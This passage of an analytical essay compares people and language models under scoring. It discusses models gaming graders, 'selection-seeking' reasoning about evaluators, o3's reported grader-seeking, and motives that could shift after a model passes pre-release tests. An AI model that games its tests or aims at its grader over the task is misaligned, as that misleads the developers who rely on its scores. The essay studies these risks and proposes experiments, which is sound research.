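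Some strategies may still never come up, because real learners never try most of what they could do. Certain theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the most rewarding behaviour, but they assume that it explores thoroughly. Turner jokes that if those theorems applied to people, we would have to travel to the other side of the world to take an extremely rewarding drug.

People and models also learn from scores differently. A teacher can change her lessons because she hears that a colleague has lost his job, before she is rewarded or penalized herself. A model in training typically starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, which affect it only through changes to its weights.

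Heavy exposure to scoring might make a set of separate habits more likely in a model than in a person. A student with three exams can't learn by trial and error, so she has to work out what the examiner wants. A model that makes thousands of attempts at similar tasks can learn a separate trick for each without representing the grader. Heavy scoring therefore makes gaming more likely in models, but whether it also makes selection-seeking more likely probably depends on how varied the tasks are.

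If Byrnes is right that approval acts as a reward, people receive rewards all day too. But a teacher's rewards come from pupils, friends and family as well as her employer, and they often conflict. The rewards in a training run come from graders that one company chose. If those graders share a mistake, the model has no other source of reward to offset it.

### Quitting, arguing and changing one's mind

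People can also leave, as many of Wells Fargo's branch staff did, or stay and argue, as ambulance crews did about the eight-minute target.

Quitting protects an honest person more reliably than it protects the organisation, because the work may pass to people who don't mind gaming the metric. An honest psychiatrist who stopped taking cases in Broward County would have kept her judgment and could have used it elsewhere. But if a model's honest answers score badly, training weakens its tendency to give them.

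A model can object that a test is wrong, but the objection earns no reward if the grader only runs the tests. Developers can read such objections and fix the test, much as an employer can listen to complaints. If they don't, the model's inability to leave or bargain makes gaming more likely during training. It also makes selection-seeking more likely if the model has begun to reason about its grader.

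People's motives also change through culture. Mallen wrote in 2026 that the selection model he had developed with Shlegeris leaves out important influences. He thinks cultural evolution explains a huge amount of human motivation that selection among our ancestors doesn't. He expects cultural evolution to shape the motives of AI models too, once they are coherent and stable enough, especially if they can communicate with each other, keep memories and control their own learning. A model that passed every test before release could then acquire different motives while in use.

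Culture could push those motives either way. Wells Fargo employees taught each other how to game the sales goals, but professions teach their members to refuse to falsify records. A group of models might pass on tricks for satisfying graders, or a norm of reporting such tricks.

Mallen adds that reflection might turn out to be the main influence on what AI models want. Reflection can lead people to reject a motive. Byrnes thinks we mostly want to have the desires our friends and heroes would admire, so a banker who is ashamed of chasing sales may decide to become a different person. He expects an AI without a reward for approval to use reflection mostly to pursue its existing aims more effectively.

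If so, reflection would preserve whichever motive formed first. A selection-seeker that reflected on its aims would become better at seeking selection, and Turner's robot would protect its interest in tidying. But if a model inherits some concern for approval from human writing, reflection might lead it to stop chasing scores. The effects of culture and reflection are therefore uncertain, and evidence from training alone won't reveal them.

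### Models that have read about exams

Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about exams, sales quotas and ways around both. The resemblance between the Edinburgh cue-seekers and o3 is therefore weaker evidence that scoring makes any learner study its evaluator than it would be if o3 had learned without human writing.

An example with invented numbers shows how much imitation of human text can weaken the evidence. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that scoring has this effect on learners in general. If a model would study its grader 80 percent of the time when the theory is true and 20 percent when it is false, seeing it do so once should raise our confidence to 80 percent. But if imitation makes the behaviour common either way, at 90 percent when the theory is true and 70 percent when it is false, the same observation should raise our confidence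 only to about 56 percent.

Inheritance from pretraining can't fully explain o3's preference for the grader, because that preference grew after pretraining had ended. Reinforcement learning must have added something or drawn out something that was already there. We can't tell which from the trend, because a model that learned to act more like the ambitious students in its pretraining data might show the same trend.

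A model's written reasoning is even more open to this problem. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI models talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Only the last would make it the kind of agent he doubted would emerge.

Training on text about AI adds a risk with no close human parallel. Turner suggests that models may learn from such text that clever AI systems always pursue reward, come to see themselves as clever AI systems, and act accordingly. Training text therefore probably makes selection-seeking more likely in models, but it also makes their resemblance to people weaker evidence for a general rule.

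Researchers could separate the two influences by removing the relevant text before pretraining and then running the same reinforcement learning. Turner has proposed a version of this test that leaves out writing about AI. To test the comparison with people, researchers would also have to remove writing about exams, quotas and bosses. That would be much harder because people write so much about school and work.
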